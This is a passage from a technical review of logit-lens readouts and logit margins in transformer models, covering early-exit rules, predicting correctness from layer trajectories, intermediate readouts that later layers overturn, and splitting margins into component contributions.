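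The top probability and the probability gap both accepted many tokens, with thresholds that changed smoothly from layer to layer. The raw top logit gave unstable thresholds, as expected, because it can rise or fall without changing any probability. The change in a token's probability since the previous layer accepted few tokens. Xie and colleagues did not test the logit margin.

The final rule requires both the top probability and the gap to pass their thresholds. At high confidence, the gap condition adds little. The runner-up's probability is at most $1 - p_{(1)}$, so the gap is at least $2p_{(1)} - 1$, and a top probability of 0.95 guarantees a gap of at least 0.9. The rule compares only 30 candidate tokens for Llama 2 and 80 for Llama 3. The thresholds are set to target at least 99% agreement on the calibration text.

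With exits allowed from layer 8 on, Llama2-7B used an average of 22.8 of its 32 layers across the tasks. Its accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, at 42.9% against 43.1%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.32 to 6.42 despite the high agreement. Perplexity depends on the probability of the word that actually comes next, and an early readout can have the same top token as the final layer but spread the rest of the probability differently. The speedup was at most 1.27 times, or 3.16 times when half the weights had to be loaded from slower memory.

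Early exit may save less computation in newer models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several models with an oracle that exits once a layer's logits are similar enough to the final ones, by cosine similarity. They measured the largest share of layers each model could skip while losing no more than five points of accuracy. On MMLU, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers and Llama3-8B only 0.2%. The highest figure was 7.3%, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

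These numbers do not set an upper limit for all exit rules, because a rule can aim to preserve the top token rather than keep the logits similar. Cosine similarity covers the whole vocabulary, including the many tokens that have no chance of being chosen. Hu's measurements of saturation layers suggest more room for early exit. For about two thirds of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens, the top prediction had stopped changing by three quarters of the way through the layers. An oracle for the top token could therefore have skipped at least a sixth of the layers on that text, though some of the text was repetitive. Hu also found that gpt-oss-20B's top prediction stopped changing latest of six models, although the model is the best candidate for early exit according to Wei and colleagues. They observed that its logits as a whole stabilise early while tokens with close scores keep changing rank. In that case,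 a rule based on logit similarity would exit before the top token was final.

### Using the whole trajectory

Even after a model has run every layer and early exit is no longer useful, the intermediate readouts may help show whether the final answer is right. There is some evidence that how early a token settles is related to whether it is correct. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that when GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, the second-ranked token was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it was determined only in the last layer. They did not check whether the early-settling tokens simply had higher probabilities.

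Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, applied the idea to tool calls, the commands a language model uses to operate other software. A wrong call can delete files, so users want to know which calls to trust. They used the logit lens to decode a complete command from each layer of three Llama models, then measured how similar each was to the final command. They trained a classifier on 1,500 calls labelled as correct or incorrect. It combined these similarities with the model's raw confidence, which is the product of the probabilities of the command's tokens.

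For Llama3-8B, this reduced calibration error from 0.184 to 0.040. That improvement isn't evidence for the value of intermediate layers, because recalibrating the raw confidence alone gave 0.039 to 0.041. To see whether the layers helped with decisions, they scored each method by its usefulness. A correct call earns 1, a wrong call costs $c$, and making no call earns 0, so a call is worthwhile when its chance of being right exceeds

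$$\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 1$, the best version of the classifier scored 0.100 per request, compared with 0.033 for the better of the two recalibrated baselines. When the penalty for wrong calls was small, the methods scored nearly the same, because almost every call was worth making.

Raw confidence was still the most important input, with about three times the weight of any other in the best version. The learned weights did not show the pattern Subramani and colleagues had expected, in which gradual refinement would indicate a trustworthy command and a sudden late change would indicate an untrustworthy one. The method did no better than the recalibrated baselines on a tool that was missing from the training data.

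In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested similar features on factual questions with six models. At each layer, they recorded the entropy of the readout and the rank and probability of the token that the model eventually produced. In every model, classifiers trained on all the layers before the last had a higher AUROC than classifiers trained on the last layer alone. But the earlier-layer classifiers had dozens of times as many inputs, and when all layers were available, the final layer's entropy and probability were the most important features. The earlier layers therefore seem to make a modest contribution rather than being more informative than the output.

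Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, asked models whether a statement was true and reduced the logit trajectory to six numbers per layer: the average logit across spellings of each of the words "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect". They fed these numbers, from the first layer up to a chosen one, to a small neural network and tested it on subjects absent from its training data.

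| Model | Model's own answer | Six logits per layer | Probe on one layer's full vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 50.8% | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 81.9% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.5% |

The six logits did about as well as thousands of coordinates, which is good evidence that they retain most of the information relevant to this question. However, the accuracies are for judging whether the statement is true, not directly for spotting the model's mistakes. For the largest model, the network was right only 0.7 percentage points more often than the model itself. Lee and Yoshinaga also report that the true and false groups stay closer together when the model is wrong. A useful margin would require this, but their plot shows the tokens' ranks, and tokens far apart in rank can have similar logits.

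### A comparison that uses the answer

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, reports that a trajectory score predicts correctness better than the final softmax probability does. On 32,453 tokens of ordinary English, with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the AUROC was 0.815 for the trajectory score and 0.778 for the softmax probability.

The trajectory score tracks the correct next word in the text, not the token the model predicts. Like the truth margin, it can therefore be computed only when the correct word is known. Its three parts measure how steadily the word's rank improves, how early it enters the top 100, and the share of layers in which it is in the top ten. The last part has by far the largest weight.

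The answer key alone could produce a score this high. A prediction is right only if the correct token ranks first at the end, so every right prediction has the correct token in the final top ten. Suppose that 63% of wrong predictions have it outside the top ten, and that the score records nothing except whether it is inside. A right prediction then outscores a wrong one 63% of the time and ties the other 37%, for an AUROC of

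$$0.63 + \tfrac12 \times 0.37 = 0.815.$$

That score would contain no information about the model's confidence. Softmax lacks this advantage but still comes within 0.04 of the trajectory score overall. When the softmax probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, softmax does much better than the trajectory score, at 0.837 against 0.601.

The same problem affects the project's warning that the model is wrong 86.1% of the time when the correct token rises only in the last quarter of the layers. A correct token that ranks low until late often fails to reach first place. These tokens have an average softmax probability of 0.035, compared with 0.166 for tokens that rise early, which undercuts Rathi's argument that softmax can't identify such cases. A fair version of the warning would follow the model's own final top token through the layers, as Liu and colleagues did.

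LayerLens also simulates early exits, using its own definition of saturation: five consecutive layers at which the correct token's rank is the same. Exits at the first of those layers agreed with the full model 95.7% of the time and saved 5.1% of the computation. Much of that agreement is automatic, since tokens whose rank never stabilizes count as exits at the last layer. Proper nouns, for example, agreed 100% of the time and saved nothing. Conjunctions such as "and" saved 21.2%, but agreed only 84.6% of the time. A practical rule would save less, because the model would have to run four more layers to confirm that the rank was stable.

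### Probes trained to predict correctness

A more direct approach is to train a probe on the model's vectors to predict whether the answer will be right, without converting them to scores over the vocabulary. This resembles Schuster and colleagues' exit classifier, except that the labels come from an answer key instead of the full model. The probe can use information that has no effect on the logits.

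Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on a model that forecasts world events and states a probability for each forecast. The model was overconfident. When it stated a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. A probe on layer 21 of 36, using vectors from across the model's written reasoning, cut the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044. The probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as the stated probabilities did (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758, respectively). Since it improved only the calibration, recalibrating the stated probabilities might have achieved much the same.

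On two general-purpose models from the GLM family, the probes also had a higher AUROC than the stated confidence. Some of the reasoning texts revealed the answer or the probability before the end, which could have helped the probes. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those texts, the probes had a clear advantage of 0.11 on the larger model, but their advantage of 0.055 on the smaller model was uncertain.

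Their maths experiment is more relevant to margins, because it compares a probe with a confidence score computed from the token probabilities. They trained the probes on one set of problems and tested on competition problems from other sources.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, token probabilities | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
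| Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The probe ranked answers better in both models, so the vectors contained information about correctness that the token probabilities lacked. The probability score covers the whole response, including hundreds of words of working that have little bearing on the result, while the probe uses the vector just before the final answer. A top-two margin at that position would have been more comparable to the probe. The probe was also trained on about 4,000 questions with known answers, whereas a margin needs labelled examples only to measure how reliable it is.

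## Confident readouts that later layers overturn

Later layers overturn an intermediate readout when its top token, A, is not the token the model finally outputs, B. The late correction of confidence doesn't count, because it changes confidence rather than answers. An overturn requires a minimum change in the logits. If the top-two margin is $m_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and $m_L$ at the last layer, A leads B by at least $m_\ell$ early on and B leads A by at least $m_L$ at the end, so

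$$m_{B,A}^{(L)} - m_{B,A}^{(\ell)} \;\ge\; m_\ell + m_L.$$

If the early readout ranks token A first by a margin of 6 and the final output ranks token B first by a margin of 1, the later layers have to shift the margin between A and B by at least 7. Under the logit lens, rescaling the hidden vector can't change which token scores higher, so the later layers have to add a component that favours B over A.

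Some overturned readouts are wrong from the start, such as those that only repeat the input token. Others are correct, but later layers replace them. A third group represents something other than what the final output predicts, such as the next concept rather than the next word. A large margin would be misleading in the first group but useful in the other two, provided the user knew what the readout represented.

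### Frequent words as early guesses

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied tuned lenses to four open models on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer but about 33% of the final outputs. Later layers replaced about 80% of these frequent early tokens. When the first layer's top token was not among the hundred most frequent tokens, later layers replaced it almost every time.

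The study interprets the frequent tokens as statistical guesses. The first layer has gathered little context, and without context the best guess is a common word. But these guesses can't be independent of the text, because about 20% of them match the final output. A guess made without using the text could match that often only if one token made up a fifth of all final outputs. The most common final output is "the", which makes up only 4% to 5% of the corpus. The first layer therefore probably uses some of the input, for example by predicting words that tend to follow the current one.

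The logit lens shows mostly rare tokens in the early layers, whereas the tuned lens shows frequent ones, so the study checked whether the frequent tokens were an artefact of the tuned lens. In one check, each token's average probability under the tuned lens was close to its average in the final output, so the lens wasn't exaggerating frequent tokens. This is weak evidence about the vectors, because training pushes the lens towards the correct averages, and it could learn them even from vectors that contained no information.

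In a second, stronger check, the researchers retrained the lens with the influence of "the" on the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a far rarer word. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. But the other frequent tokens kept their full influence, so if the lens learned to raise frequent tokens as a group, it would have raised "the" too.

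In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's early improvement came from the constant vector it adds at each layer, and neither check rules out that the guess in Pythia does too. If it does, the frequent tokens are largely the lens's default and not something the model has written into its residual stream. Decoding the early layers without the constant would test this.

A separate experiment, which used no lens, shows that early vectors are provisional. The researchers took the vector at the answer position of a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and copied it into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. Pythia still answered with one of the letters A to D after a copy into an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a copy into a late layer. Later layers can therefore replace what a vector holds only up to a certain depth.

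The study reports ranks, replacement rates and average probabilities, but not margins. The margins of the frequent guesses may well have been small. For example, if a readout gave 5% to "the" and 4% to the runner-up, the margin would be only 0.22. The logit lens is more likely to produce a large margin at these layers because it isn't trained to give an average prediction when a vector is uninformative.

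### Right answers lost to false examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied an error they could induce by changing the prompt. They gave language models a series of labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. The labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently swapped in others, so that, for example, every vegetable was labelled "sport" and every sport "animal". They used the logit lens to measure accuracy on the new item at each layer, across 14 datasets covering tasks such as sentiment and topic classification.

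In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels in the prompt were right or wrong. After a certain depth, accuracy kept improving with right labels and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this split occurred between layers 13 and 14 for nearly all the datasets. The table compares the full models with versions whose late layers Halawi and colleagues had switched off, which gives the same result as a logit-lens readout before those layers. They switched off the layers after layer 30 in GPT2-XL, layer 16 in GPT-J and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX.

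| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers off | Right labels, full model | Right labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J shows a large effect here. Its accuracy is 10.3 points higher at layer 16 than at the end, so on at least 10.3% of items the readout was right at layer 16 and the final output was wrong. The false examples had already affected the readout by layer 16, where the gap between right and wrong labels was 16 points, more than half of the final 28.

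Attention causes much of the loss in accuracy. Switching off only GPT-J's late attention heads raised accuracy with wrong labels to 47.6%, while switching off only its late MLPs gave 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item, and called them "false induction heads". They used a toy dataset to choose the five strongest, about 1% of GPT-J's heads. Removing these five closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap on the 14 real datasets, with little loss when the labels were right. Removing five random heads barely helped.

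#### What the 6.5 logits measure

The study's one figure in logits comes from the toy dataset, where the five heads favoured the false label over the true one by an average of 6.5, against −0.04 for random heads. This score is good evidence of the direction in which the heads push, but it doesn't show whether they push far enough to overturn a large margin. Halawi and colleagues decoded each head's output on its own, after normalisation, which scales even a tiny output up to a standard length. If a head's output were a tenth as long as the residual vector to which it was added, a score of 6.5 would correspond to a shift of only about 0.65.

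The study doesn't report the readouts' margins. In its accuracy figure for tasks with two labels, a readout counts as right if the probability of the correct label is above that label's median across the dataset. This removes a constant bias towards one label, but a readout can count as right even when the wrong label has the higher logit. Some of the right answers lost in later layers may therefore never have had a positive truth margin.

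#### Right according to which key?

Whether these readouts were right also depends on how the prompt is interpreted. The answer key uses the true labels, but a prompt that labels every vegetable a "sport" can reasonably be read as defining a new code. The final output follows that code more often than chance errors would explain. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the label implied by the swap about twice as often after 40 false examples as with no examples.

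To test whether the model was only learning a new code, Halawi and colleagues replaced the film review labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Accuracy again fell in the later layers, but the intermediate readouts, which had beaten chance with the original labels, no longer did. This suggests that the middle layers use the ordinary meanings of the labels and that attention in later layers adds the pattern from the examples. The readout at layer 16 is right about the review's sentiment but may be wrong about which label the prompt calls for.

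### A letter count that the readout may never have shown

Letter counting avoids this problem because its answers are unambiguous. Datta and colleagues asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word, with the correct answers split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. Most of the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" almost every time, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly over the three counts.

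Yet linear probes could recover the right count from the models' vectors. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers, including when the model went on to give a wrong answer. The researchers tested the probes on words that weren't in the training set, so the probes couldn't have memorised the counts. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy was lower and stayed below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B.

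Datta and colleagues conclude that the last layers suppress the right count. Their main measure is the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the right one. They tracked this gap with the logit lens over about 100 wrong predictions per model, and it grew sharply in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP added about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention 9 and its MLP 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the increase, 7.5 points, came from the last MLP.

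A growing probability gap doesn't establish suppression, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| | Probability of the wrong answer | Probability of the right answer | Probability gap | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.69 |
| Last layer | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 0.69 |

The gap grows 250-fold even though the right answer becomes 250 times more probable and the logit margin between the right and wrong answers doesn't change. The later layers have only moved probability from other words to numbers. Because the sample contains only wrong predictions, the final gap has to be positive. A plot of the logit margin would distinguish this from real suppression. Datta and colleagues define such a margin, the logit of the right count minus the average of its two strongest rivals, but they use it for a different experiment, in which they copied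 vectors between prompts. That experiment gives some independent support for suppression. Copying the output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer from a prompt where the right count was favoured made the result worse, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts.

The study doesn't show that the right count was ever the top token of an early readout. A probe learns its own direction for each count, and the unembedding may not read that direction. In that case, the model fails because the information never reaches the output, not because later layers overturn a correct early readout. An early readout could then be confident but wrong, since neither its margin nor its top token reflects the count that the probe finds.

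### Winning moves that a chess network drops

The clearest examples of later layers replacing a correct readout come from chess. The chess program Leela Chess Zero uses a transformer that outputs a probability for every legal move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to the transformer's 15 layers and tested it on puzzles with a single clearly winning move. They found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate readout chose the winning move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved under otherwise similar selection criteria.

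With a readout at every layer, some will find the right move by luck, but 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved just before the last MLP, so in most cases that single component replaced the winning move. The winning line includes a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, while the network's final choice was a quiet move in 68.3%. The network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, was higher for the position after the right move in 97.0% of cases.

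Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to a learned preference for safe play. When they steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Most of the solutions are sacrifices, so a general push towards aggressive play would probably recover many of them. The recovery rate therefore doesn't prove that the network had computed each solution in full.

The average entropy of the move probabilities also stayed roughly constant through the layers, but the ranking of the moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers. Measured by entropy, the middle readouts were therefore about as confident as the final one, even though they ranked the moves quite differently. Entropy doesn't determine the margin between the two best moves, so it's unknown how large a lead the top move in the middle layers had before it was overtaken.

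### The English word before the Chinese one

The best-known readouts that seem to answer a different question come from multilingual models. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate. When that word was "fleur", the final output was 花, Chinese for "flower". But the readouts from several middle layers were the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

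The experiments used Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so both probabilities could be read directly. They also covered German, French and Russian, and two tasks besides translation: repeating a word and filling a gap in a sentence. On translation and gap-filling, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had much probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell, and the Chinese word's overtook it near the end. The order was the same in models with 32, 40 and 80 layers.

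Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that a concept's vector lies closer to the English word's row of the unembedding than to the Chinese word's row because the model has seen so much more English, which made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text. They prefer this to the explanation that the model translates into English, works there and translates back. If they are right, "flower" would be the best available word for the concept, even though it is the wrong prediction for the next token.

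The margin depends on whether the researcher scores the exact word or the concept. Suppose a middle layer's readout gives "flower" 60%, 花 10% and the strongest unrelated token 5%, and later layers replace "flower" with 花, which has the same meaning. The truth margin of 花 is $\log(0.10/0.60) = -1.8$, so the readout counts as wrong. If both words count as the same answer, their grouped margin over the unrelated token is $\log(0.70/0.05) = 2.6$, so the readout counts as right.

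Wendler and colleagues report probabilities and entropy, but not margins. In the 80-layer model, entropy was 14 bits in the first 40 layers, close to the maximum of 15. From layer 41 to layer 70, while English dominated, it was 1 to 2 bits, so these readouts were confident by that measure. But an entropy of about 1 bit is compatible with a margin of 0, if two words each have half the probability, or of about 13, if one word has 95% and the rest is spread evenly over the vocabulary.

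### Later tests of the English readouts

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) looked for the same effect in ordinary sentences. They had four models write text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared among the logit lens's top tokens before the model produced the word. It did for 41% of the Mandarin words from Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71% of those from Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Aya and Llama-3.1-70B, grammatical words such as articles and prepositions rarely did.

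Schut and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on a readout. Adding a vector to the residual stream can push a model to write about a given topic, and vectors computed from English sentences worked better than those computed from sentences in the output language. They take this as support for an English-centred space. It could also mean that the models represent topics more clearly in the language they handle best, which would make the English vectors less noisy.

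Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, found that the intermediate language is often not English. They had two models translate single words from three languages into 36, and counted a readout as correct if it expressed the right meaning in any language except the source. English accounted for 48.5% of the correct intermediate readouts in Llama-3.1-8B and 30.7% in Aya-23-8B. Most of the rest were in other widely used languages. About 92% of the correct final answers had appeared at an earlier layer in a language other than the target. This is more consistent with a stage of concepts shared across languages than with a route through English alone.

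The same experiment shows that a model can lose the concept as well as the word. When the target was a language with little training data, such as Marathi, correct words in other languages disappeared in the last layers and no correct Marathi word replaced them. Translation failures of this kind explained more than half of the errors for 78% of the language pairs in Llama and 65% in Aya. The scoring favors the intermediate readouts, because they count as correct if a correct word appears at any of several layers in any of dozens of languages, while the final output must be correct in the target language. Bafna and colleagues and Schut and colleagues both use the top tokens, which don't show how large a lead those tokens had over other tokens.

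*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in the script of the logit lens's top tokens. When a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model was given questions in Hindi, these tokens were mostly in Latin script until the final layers. This is consistent with English, but many other languages also use Latin script.

#### Three decoders, three answers

All these readouts come from the logit lens. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, used the same vectors to compare it with the tuned lens and a third method that doesn't decode words. The third method compares a vector with the typical vectors for text in each language and gives the probability that it belongs to each language's group.

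The methods disagreed systematically, with the logit lens finding the most English. The tuned lens moved probability towards the language of the task because it is trained to match the final output. Wendler and colleagues had predicted this when they chose not to use it. The comparison of vectors also found less English than the logit lens, especially between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers, and often placed vectors closest to a language that was neither English nor the one in the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right because nobody knows the true internal language, if there is one.

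The disagreement persisted at higher confidence. When the researchers tracked two models through training, they counted only cases where a language other than the task's had a probability of at least 0.6. In OLMo-2-7B, such cases were rare when the researchers compared vectors but moderately common when they generated short texts from the intermediate layers and classified their language. The threshold is less strict than it sounds, because a probability of 0.6 guarantees a log-odds lead of only 0.41 over all other languages combined. It also applies to languages rather than to the next token.

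### What a large margin at one layer supports

The translation results limit what a researcher can claim about the layer being read. If the logit lens scores "flower" far above 花, that reflects how the unembedding scores the layer's vector, and the tuned lens may score 花 higher from the same vector. The margin therefore describes one decoder's output at one layer. Claims about what the model believes, or which language it works in, need other evidence.

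The margin doesn't measure what later layers will add, so a claim about the final output needs even more evidence. In GPT-J, the late attention heads bring in false labels from elsewhere in the prompt. At layer 12, the vector at the prediction position may not yet contain that information, in which case no function of the vector could reliably predict the change. In Leela, the last MLP makes most of the replacements, and an MLP uses only the vectors already present. A probe on those vectors could therefore in principle predict the change, even if the margin doesn't indicate it.

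Large leads can also shrink quickly. In the PaliGemma error described earlier, the last four layers cut a lead of 9.57 for "No" to about 0.18, assuming that "Yes" had the rest of the final probability. "No" still ranked first, but a slightly larger shift would have put "Yes" ahead.

To use a margin as a forecast, a researcher has to measure how often readouts with that margin keep their top token in the final layer, using the same lens, layer and kind of prompt. The ranks, accuracies and average probabilities in these studies don't give that rate. A rate measured on prompts with correct examples also might not hold for prompts with false ones, since Halawi and colleagues found that accuracy on the two was similar in the early layers but very different at the end.

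## Using margins to find when and where a model settles an answer

Interpretability researchers also use margins to find which parts of a model produce an answer and when the model settles on it. Pairwise margins suit this work because each is, apart from normalisation, a sum of contributions from the model's parts.

### Splitting a margin into contributions

The final residual vector is the input vector plus the outputs of all the layers. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs separately. If $a_{k,i}$ is the output of head $i$ in layer $k$ and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP, the margin of token A over token B is

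$$m_{A,B} = \frac{1}{s}\,(w_A - w_B)\cdot\Big(h_0 + \sum_k \sum_i a_{k,i} + \sum_k m_k\Big),$$

where $s$ is the scale by which the final normalisation divides the vector. Multiplying out the bracket gives one term per component. (GPT-2's longer version of the normalisation still gives a sum, plus a constant.)

The standard example is indirect-object identification, a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small in 2022. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary" and the obvious alternative is "John". They traced the answer to several groups of attention heads. Name-mover heads attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy it, while negative name-mover heads lower its logit. S-inhibition heads ("S" is for "subject") turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the name that appears twice. The table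 splits the margin of "Mary" over "John", using invented numbers and a scale of 10.

| Component | Dot product with $w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}$ | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Input vector | −1 | −0.1 |
| Name movers | 45 | 4.5 |
| Negative name movers | −18 | −1.8 |
| S-inhibition heads | 1 | 0.1 |
| All other heads | 5 | 0.5 |
| All MLPs | −2 | −0.2 |
| Total | 30 | 3.0 |

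A margin of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John". Probabilities can't be split into separate contributions the way margins can, because the effect of each contribution depends on the size of the margin without it. A contribution of 0.5 always multiplies the odds by 1.65, but in a choice between two names it adds 12 percentage points to the probability of "Mary" when they are tied and only 0.3 points when the margin is already 5.

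The split depends on the scale $s$, which every component affects, so every term must use the same scale. The difference between two layers' logit-lens margins is not the contribution of the layers in between, because the scale can change from one layer to the next. Suppose the dot product after some layer is 20 and the scale is 5, which gives a margin of 4. If the next layer adds 4 to the dot product in favour of "Mary" but raises the scale to 8, the margin falls to 3.

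The split also counts only what each component adds directly to the output. In the table, the S-inhibition heads contribute 0.1. But if removing them made the name movers copy "John" nearly as strongly as "Mary", the name movers' contribution might fall from 4.5 to 0.5. The margin would then drop from 3.0 to −1.1, a change about 40 times as large as the S-inhibition heads' direct contribution.

### Activation patching

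Activation patching measures direct and indirect effects together. The researcher runs the model on a pair of prompts with different answers, such as the one above and a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the answer is "John". They then copy one component's output from the first run into the second, let the later layers respond, and record how far the margin moves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{second}}}{m_{\text{first}} - m_{\text{second}}}.$$

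If the margin of "Mary" over "John" is 3 in the first run, −3 in the second and 0.6 after the patch, the recovery is 0.6. A patch that moved the margin from −3 to −0.6 would have a recovery of 0.4 but leave "John" ahead, so a researcher who recorded only the top answer would see no effect.

Ablation, a related method, removes a component, usually by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many prompts. The resulting change in the margin combines the loss of the component's direct contribution, the reactions of later components, and the change in scale. If later heads compensate for the missing output, a component that normally contributes a lot to the margin can appear unimportant.

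### A smaller margin with the same top answer

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) uses ablation to test whether three models solve the same tasks with the same kinds of attention heads. Two are ordinary transformers, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. The third, OLMoE 1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 expert networks in a layer. Xu picked heads by what they attend to and replaced their outputs with averages. The kinds of heads that mattered most differed between models. On the indirect-object task, they were heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE.

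Some removals had very different effects on the margin and on top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts for which the right answer ranks first in the whole vocabulary.

| Model and task | Heads removed | Average margin | Change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, indirect object | 5 S-inhibition heads | 3.95 → 0.95 | +0.6 points |
| OLMo, greater-than | 5 heads that attend to the starting year | 5.0 → 3.0 | −0.6 points |
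| Pythia, indirect object | Name movers and S-inhibition heads | 4.00 → −0.47 | −53 points |

In the greater-than task, a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is right. The margin is the average logit of the right numbers minus that of the wrong ones. This margin can shrink while the best right number still has a higher logit than the wrong ones, so part of the mismatch comes from measuring different tokens.

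On the indirect-object task, Xu concludes that in OLMoE the name movers determine which token wins and the S-inhibition heads determine the size of its lead. Removing the name movers lowers top-1 accuracy by 18 points. But a single sum of contributions could explain both effects. Before any removal, the indirect object outranks the subject on 99.6% of prompts but is the top token on only 58.6%, because function words and punctuation often outrank both names. Removing the S-inhibition heads may mainly raise the subject's logit, which doesn't change the top token as long as the subject stays below the indirect object. Removing the name movers lowers the indirect object's logit relative to everything else, so more function words outrank it. The truth margin would help test this explanation.

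It is also unclear how much of the fall from 3.95 to 0.95 is specific to the S-inhibition heads. As a control, Xu removed ten random sets of five heads from the same layers, but tabulated only the drop in top-1 accuracy, which averaged 10.6 points. Removing random heads may have shrunk the margin too.

Xu argues that ablation studies should report both measures, since top-1 accuracy alone would have missed the first two effects in the table. The margin between the two names can also miss effects, because it doesn't show whether some other word ranks first. Removing OLMoE's previous-token heads raised top-1 accuracy by 26 points. The subject had outranked the indirect object on only 0.4% of prompts before the removal, so nearly all of the gain must come from prompts where another word had ranked above both names. An average margin also hides differences between prompts. Pythia's average fell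 below zero, but the model still gave the right name on 37.6% of prompts.

### Dating a decision by generated tokens

These experiments show where an answer comes from. To find when a model settles on it, researchers track the margin either through the layers at one token or across the tokens the model writes. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks it across tokens as Qwen3-4B fills in a five-line template to decide whether the sum of four numbers is even. The first three lines give two partial sums and the total, the fourth gives "even" or "odd", and the last gives the verdict, "yes" or "no".

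After each generated token, they computed the probability that the model would continue directly with the verdict line for "yes" and for "no". The log ratio of the two, $\delta_t$, is a pairwise margin between whole answers. It comes from the model's full output, not from an intermediate layer. If $a_t$ is the answer that leads after token $t$, $a^*$ is the answer the model eventually gives and $T$ is the token at which the verdict appears, the commitment time is

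$$\tau = \min\{t < T : a_t = a^*,\; |\delta_t| \ge 2,\; a_u = a^* \text{ for all } t \le u < T\}.$$

The model has committed once its eventual answer leads by at least 2 (88% confidence) and never loses the lead again. After this commitment time, the lead can fall below 2 as long as it stays positive.

On the main template, commitment came an average of 17.4 tokens before the verdict, in responses that took 43.1 tokens to reach it. Raising the threshold from 2 to 8 shortened this lead only to 13.7 tokens. The lead is less striking than it sounds because the template makes the model write "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict. A reader can tell the answer from that word, or from the total above it, but the program records the answer only at "yes" or "no". The median lead was 10 tokens, which probably puts commitment at around the point where the model writes the total. In a stricter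 repeat, the average lead was 3.5 tokens, about the distance from "even" to "yes" if the template kept the same last two lines.

The margin tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is correct. When asked which of two sums is larger, the model settled on a wrong answer in eight cases, an average of 18.6 tokens before giving it.

#### Reading the answer margin from a layer

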